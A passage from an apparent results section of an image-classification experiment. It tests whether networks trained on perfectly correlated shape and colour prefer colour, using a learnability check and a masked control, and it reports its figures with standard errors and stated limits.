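> Ten networks trained on 5,000 pictures in which every square was red and every circle was blue. On 1,000 new pictures with random colours, they averaged 0.62 (standard error 0.03), scoring 0.97 on the familiar combinations of shape and colour and 0.27 on the new ones. For the learnability check, ten more networks with the same architecture trained on 5,000 pictures with random colours, for the same number of passes. Each experiment began with a search of 20 settings, which used held-out pictures from that experiment's own training source and none of the test pictures. Under the protocol, fixed before training, an average below 0.70 over all ten networks in the check would have ruled out any conclusion about a preference for colour. The ten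 averaged 0.80 (standard error 0.05), with eight scoring about 0.875 and two staying at 0.50. Another ten networks, which saw the same pictures with a black patch over every shape, averaged 0.50. The networks trained on red squares and blue circles scored 0.18 below the check's average (standard error 0.06) and achieved 0.40 of its improvement over guessing (standard error 0.12). This learner can usually learn to classify these drawings by shape, so inability is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The check does not cover other architectures or photographs.
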